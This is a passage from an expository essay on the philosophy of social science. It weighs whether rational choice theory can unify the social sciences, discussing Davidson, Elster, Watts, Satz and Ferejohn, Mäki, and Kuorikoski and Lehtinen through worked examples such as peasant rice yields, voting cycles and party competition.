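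Rational choice theorists can say the same of the flea market. Each seller may have compared a Saturday at the market with a Saturday at home and chosen the better one, and the mixture of goods on the tables would still be an accident. The models of revolutions and hit songs support this reply. Contingent outcomes are compatible with a single theory of action, so Little's argument counts heavily only against the strongest version of the universal claim, which promises law-like results about society. Against the weaker versions, he has to rely on the fourth premise, that people act from many kinds of motive and don't always reason in the same way. The flea market example doesn't help to answer the question Sen raised about duty, which is whether all those motives can fit into one ranking of options.

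Little's conclusion is not very bleak. In *Social science or social studies?* he says researchers can measure populations, trace the origins of a war and find real causal connections, such as the effect of transport networks on the spread of ideas and germs. He compares the resulting knowledge to a large toolbox rather than an orrery, the clockwork model that shows where the planets will be.

### Causes without laws

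The American philosopher Donald Davidson also denied that there are strict laws of human action, but his argument would hold even if everyone were alike and lived in identical villages.

In 1963 Davidson argued that a person's reasons cause her actions. If Anna takes an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry, her belief and her wish make her take it. A few years later he argued that no strict law connects such causes to their effects. A strict law has no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal". Suppose a theorist proposes that anyone who expects rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Anna might still leave hers at home because she needs both hands for the shopping. The theorist can add "unless she wants something else more". But to find out what she wants more, he has to look at what she does and at many of her other beliefs and wishes, and assume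 that they are largely consistent.

Davidson thought that treating someone as having beliefs and wishes involves assuming that they are reasonable. A physicist measuring the temperature of an iron bar doesn't need to assume this about the bar. He concluded that because the two kinds of description are governed by such different standards, adding more conditions will never turn explanations by reasons into exact laws. Events that have nothing to do with reasons, and that psychology has no laws about, can also interfere, as when a falling branch ends Anna's shopping trip.

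Davidson's argument both supports and limits rational choice theory. If we can't understand people without assuming that they are roughly consistent, the assumption is as legitimate in medieval Genoa as in a Swiss laboratory. But the theorist then brings that assumption to the evidence, so its usefulness everywhere is no sign that he has discovered a universal fact. The argument also excludes less than it may seem to. Many generalisations have exceptions but still support predictions, such as that people buy less of a good when its price rises, and the argument gives no reason to expect fewer of them.

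Elster's doubts come from looking at what social scientists have found. An astronomer can use the planets' current positions and velocities to work out where they will be next year. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, thinks the social sciences have few explanations of this kind, if any. They have mechanisms instead, which are recurring causal processes that help explain an outcome without guaranteeing it. When a roulette wheel has come up red five times running, some gamblers believe that red is now more likely, and others believe that black is. Once a gambler has placed her bet, we can usually recognise which reaction she had, but we can't predict her bet just from knowing that both reactions exist.

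In these cases, people respond to the same thing in opposite ways. Expecting a big crowd seems to have brought people out in Leipzig and kept students at home in Hong Kong. When others give more, some people give more and some give less.

A pair of opposite mechanisms can explain whatever happens, as can the sense of duty that theorists added to the voting formula. Elster acknowledges that the explanations in his book may not be correct. He claims only that each would, if true, imply what it is meant to explain. The remedy is to find out when each mechanism operates, and Cantoni and colleagues' distinction between an annual march and a single decisive confrontation is one proposal. If further research confirmed it, the pair would become something like a law with a limited range. Elster's point is therefore mainly about how much social scientists know, whereas Davidson claimed to have found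 a limit that no research could remove.

Elster, once one of the theory's more prominent sympathisers, wrote in 2007 that it explains less than he used to think. He doubts that real people perform the calculations that fill the mathematical appendixes of economics journals. He still keeps the theory for three reasons. It explains a good deal of everyday behaviour when taken in a commonsense way. Game theory has made the structure of social situations clearer than was possible in earlier centuries. And people's desire to have good reasons for what they do works against the many mechanisms that make them irrational.

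### Imagining the teacher's reasons

An explanation that makes sense and implies the right outcome can be very hard to doubt. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers on the 48-song experiment, thinks sociologists doubt such explanations far too rarely. He argues in *Common sense and sociological explanations* (2014) that they confuse understanding an action with knowing what caused it.

Watts's main example is rational choice theory. When researchers discovered that some American teachers had been changing their pupils' answers on standardised tests, they could ask themselves what they would have done in the teachers' position, with low pay, pressure to raise scores and little chance of being caught. Physicists don't try to imagine being an electron in this way. The researchers' explanation is a story that any reader can follow, but Watts objects that we would find it just as convincing if something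 else had caused the cheating.

Such stories are unreliable partly because people who imagine a situation fill in its details without noticing, and the details can matter. Shoppers buy more German wine when the shop plays German music, but few people imagining themselves choosing a bottle would think to include the music. In daily life these errors do little harm, because we mostly predict people we know in familiar places, and we soon find out if we were wrong. A sociologist explaining a revolution in another century gets no such correction. Watts adds that theorists often imagine a crowd or a nation as one person, which is the mistake Kirman found in the representative agent.

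Watts also thinks the theory's history shows the confusion. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists such as Becker and John Harsanyi hoped to derive precise predictions from a few assumptions. As critics showed that many of the predictions were wrong, theorists gave up the assumption of self-interest, then those of full information and stable preferences, and some gave up maximising altogether. According to Watts, they went on describing their work as causal science while judging it more and more by whether it made sense of what had already happened. He wants sociologists to test explanations by their predictions. He means prediction broadly, so anyone explaining a past event at least has to say how things would have gone if the supposed causes had been different. He expects the explanations that pass to be less satisfying to read.

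In *Verstehen for Sociology*, Turco and Zuckerman (2017) agree with Watts that sociologists often offer interpretations without testing causes, but they object to treating interpretation as a diversion from the real work. ("Verstehen" is Weber's word for understanding an action from the actor's point of view.) Watts replied that their views were closer to his than they thought, and that much of their objection came from misreading what he had said about the tension between interpreting actions and testing causes.

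They have a good case, at least if interpretation comes before the test. Researchers could explain why richer Orma players contributed more only by finding out how the players saw the game. Similarly, an economist who imagines being a smoker may guess that she would cut down before a tax rise, and Gruber and Köszegi could check that guess against birth records. Watts's criticism does not undermine cases like these. It applies much more to the claim that unhappy addicts don't quit because quitting is too painful, when the pain is always assumed to be great enough, and to any explanation of 1989 that would have worked equally well if everyone had stayed at home.

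### A theory of choice for people with little choice

Ferejohn and Satz, who defended unification against Green and Shapiro's attack, start from the fact that people act on intentions in every part of social life. A theory of intentional action might therefore apply to all of it. In practice, a shared theory helps researchers use evidence from one setting in another. Once Olson had described the free rider, researchers could look for free riding in trade unions, on alpine pastures and among public radio listeners, and what they learned in one place gave them something to test in the next. With unrelated theories, they would have no reason to look. A shared theory also makes it harder to invent a special motive for each case, provided that theorists stick to it.

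Satz and Ferejohn had made a bolder argument in 1994, which Protevi (2016) sets out in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. They think that rational choice theory, in its most successful uses, describes people's surroundings, although most philosophers take it to describe what goes on in people's heads. Economists predict that firms will maximise profits, and they are often roughly right, even though one owner wants to be rich, another wants to outdo his brother, and a third just loves making shoes. A firm that strays too far from maximising profit goes out of business, so the survivors behave as if they were maximising it, whatever their owners want. Political parties are likewise easier to predict than voters, because parties have to compete for votes.

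The third example comes from the anthropologist James Scott, who studied peasants living close to starvation. Suppose a family needs 100 sacks of rice to get through the year. The old variety of rice reliably yields 110. A new one yields 160 in a good year and 80 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the new variety averages 120. Bold and timid families will both plant the old variety, because a bad year with the new one would ruin them. An observer can predict this from the yields and the size of the family, without interviewing anyone.

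Satz and Ferejohn conclude that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". This explains the table better than the contrast between toasters and rent strikes does. Voters face neither scarcity nor competition, so a person can keep voting for bad reasons for fifty years without going bankrupt. In the random-shopper model, by contrast, the budget alone makes demand slope downward.

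But the defence weakens the theory's claim to be a foundation. Protevi finds it ironic that a theory of choice predicts best where people have hardly any choice, and warns against turning those successes into a theory of human psychology. Satz and Ferejohn go further and deny that individual behaviour can explain all social phenomena, since the structure of a society sometimes explains the behaviour. They are happy with that result, but it should trouble people who wanted a foundation in individual choices, because the explanation now rests on markets, elections and harvests, which the theory of choice takes as given. Elster would also resist it, because he thinks that what people choose generally explains more than the constraints they face, though he calls this an intuition he can't prove.

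Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, proposes another way to extend the theory beyond economics. He argues that it can explain why a pattern of behaviour is resilient even where it doesn't explain how the pattern arose or what keeps it going from day to day. For example, a woman who votes out of habit and never thinks about the cost might start to think about it if voting began to cost her a whole day's wages. Self-interest would then limit her habit without having produced it. This fits the evidence on turnout rather well, since duty gets most people to the polls and obstacles keep some of them away. Pettit accepts that if explaining resilience is legitimate, then so are some explanations of customs by their useful effects on society. Many social scientists would not accept this, and Elster thinks such explanations almost never work outside biology.

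The remaining possibility is Ferejohn and Satz's suggestion that the theory may be universal only within certain classes of choice. This is sensible as long as theorists specify those classes in advance. If they defined them as wherever the theory works, the claim would be true but empty. Scarcity and competition could define such classes, because an observer can establish that a market is competitive or a village is close to starvation before seeing how anyone behaves. The theory could then be wrong within those classes, but it would not apply outside them, so it would no longer be a foundation for all of social science.

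### Two senses of unity

The theory has since spread far beyond any such border, and economists have written on marriage, suicide and rock 'n' roll. The Finnish philosopher Uskali Mäki calls this economics imperialism, a label some of its practitioners use with pride. In *Economics Imperialism*, Mäki (2008) thinks it follows the respectable ideal of unification, but he distinguishes two things that people call unification.

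Derivational unification means deriving many results from the same few premises or patterns of argument. Ontological unification means discovering that seemingly separate things are forms of the same thing or effects of the same causes. Physicists achieved ontological unification when they realised that light is an electromagnetic wave. Mäki holds that derivational unification is worth having only when it comes with ontological unification. In *Explanatory Unification* (2001) he had already used the distinction to answer people who appeal to the complexity of society, as Little does. Complexity may be a good reason to distrust purely derivational unification, but it is a weaker objection to ontological unification, because whether two phenomena share a cause is an empirical question.

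Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2010), in *Economics Imperialism and Solution Concepts in Political Science*, tried to find out which kind political scientists had got from economics. A simple formula shows how far apart the two can be. Take three firms that have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, and add up the squares of their shares:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Economists use this sum to measure how concentrated an industry is. Political scientists apply it to parties' shares of the vote, and divide 1 by the result to get an "effective number" of parties, here about 2.6. Others have used the same form to study biodiversity and income inequality. In every case it measures something real, how unevenly a total is divided, but nobody supposes that parties and species compete for the same reasons.

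The idea of equilibrium usually unites rational choice models, so Kuorikoski and Lehtinen compared its use in the two disciplines. Their political example begins with an eighteenth-century puzzle. Three councillors have to choose between a road, a school and a park.

| Councillor | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Road | School | Park |
| B | School | Park | Road |
| C | Park | Road | School |

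The road beats the school by two votes to one, the school beats the park, and the park beats the road. All three councillors have consistent preferences, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so whatever the council decides, some majority would rather have something else. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that where there is no equilibrium, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. This is the political counterpart of the theorem about market demand, since in both cases individuals' consistency is lost when their choices are combined.

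Real parliaments don't go round in circles forever, and in 1981 Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability. One answer is that procedures, such as rules about who may propose what and when, stop the circling. The American Continental Congress of 1774 to 1789 had hardly any such rules, and its members kept returning to the question of where to meet. This explanation is attractive, but it relies heavily on institutions, since we would have predicted chaos from preferences alone.

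Taken literally, the two bodies of theory imply that markets reach equilibrium and legislatures don't. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen conclude that the disciplines share research habits much more than they share causes. In both, a theorist asks whether a system could be in equilibrium, then uses the answer as a baseline for studying what real institutions add.

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen also explain why a common cause is so hard to find, and their reasoning creates a dilemma for the universal claim. Self-interest would be a common cause, but many people vote, share money with strangers and punish others at their own expense, so it isn't common enough. Consistent preferences are much more widespread, but they deny that such preferences are a cause. Saying that a person acts as if she maximised utility describes a pattern in what she does without explaining why she does it. The thick theory, which assumes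 self-interest, would therefore provide the right kind of unity, a common cause, but it is often false. The thin theory assumes only consistent preferences, and it can be true nearly everywhere because it only describes a pattern in behaviour.

A follower of Davidson could answer that preferences and beliefs are reasons, that reasons are causes, and that the thin theory therefore names a real common cause. This answer has some merit, but the idea that people act because of what they want and believe is common sense, as Watts would say, and most rivals of rational choice theory accept it too. That idea doesn't support the specific claim that people choose whatever ranks highest in a complete and transitive ordering.

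Unlike Mäki, Kuorikoski and Lehtinen don't think the lack of a common cause discredits the models. Some models pick out a shared structure, which they regard as a weaker but still worthwhile kind of unity. For example, two ice cream sellers on a beach 100 metres long do best by standing side by side in the middle. If they start at 25 and 75 metres, each gets half the customers, but the first can move to 73 metres and get nearly three quarters of them, so both edge towards the centre. Two parties that want votes will move towards the political centre for the same reason, though a bather who wants a short walk and a voter who wants lower taxes have little in common. The model's success on beaches doesn't show that actual parties do this, which takes evidence about parties. The structures are also so general that, as Kuorikoski and Lehtinen admit, almost anything could share them.

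The historian and philosopher of science Margaret Morrison studied the great unifications in physics and biology. She found that scientists accepted the unified theories because experiments supported them or the mathematics was convenient, and that unity in itself gave them no reason to believe the theories. Her finding counts against Stigler and Becker's appeal to the generality of their approach.

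### A theory or a method?

Philosophers now argue less about whether rational choice theory is true than about what kind of thing it is. DesRoches and Wells (2019), in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, take as their motto Satz and Ferejohn's remark that "it would be a mistake to adopt a single interpretation" of the theory, since the best one depends on the question. In *Revisiting the criticisms of rational choice theories*, the philosopher Catherine Herfeld reviews the standard objections. There are several rational choice theories, as the plural in her title suggests, and critics have often failed to say which one they were attacking. Allais's gambles, for instance, are a problem for expected utility, and the ultimatum game for theories that assume selfishness.

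Sorting the objections this way is fairer to the theory's defenders, but it also weakens their claim to a single foundation. If the theory of firms is about competition, the theory of smokers is about their accumulated past use, and the theory of voters is about duty and gossip, then the three share mostly a name and a way of setting up a problem.

Some defenders would settle for that and treat rational choice as a method, in which researchers look for the options, the incentives and the beliefs. Harbecke (2024), in *Rational Choice Theory between Causation and Explanation*, accepts a historical analysis showing that social scientists have mostly used it this way and have rarely treated it as a deep empirical theory. He argues that they should treat it as a theory that further research may extend, because a model that ignores the psychology of individuals may predict well but will explain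 very little. This is riskier, since a theory, unlike a method, can be false. Becker's rule of always looking for a change in prices will remain useful to economists whatever smokers turn out to be like. But a theory has to explain why some smokers want to quit and don't, and if researchers extend rational choice to cover them, they will probably have to learn from psychologists what to add.
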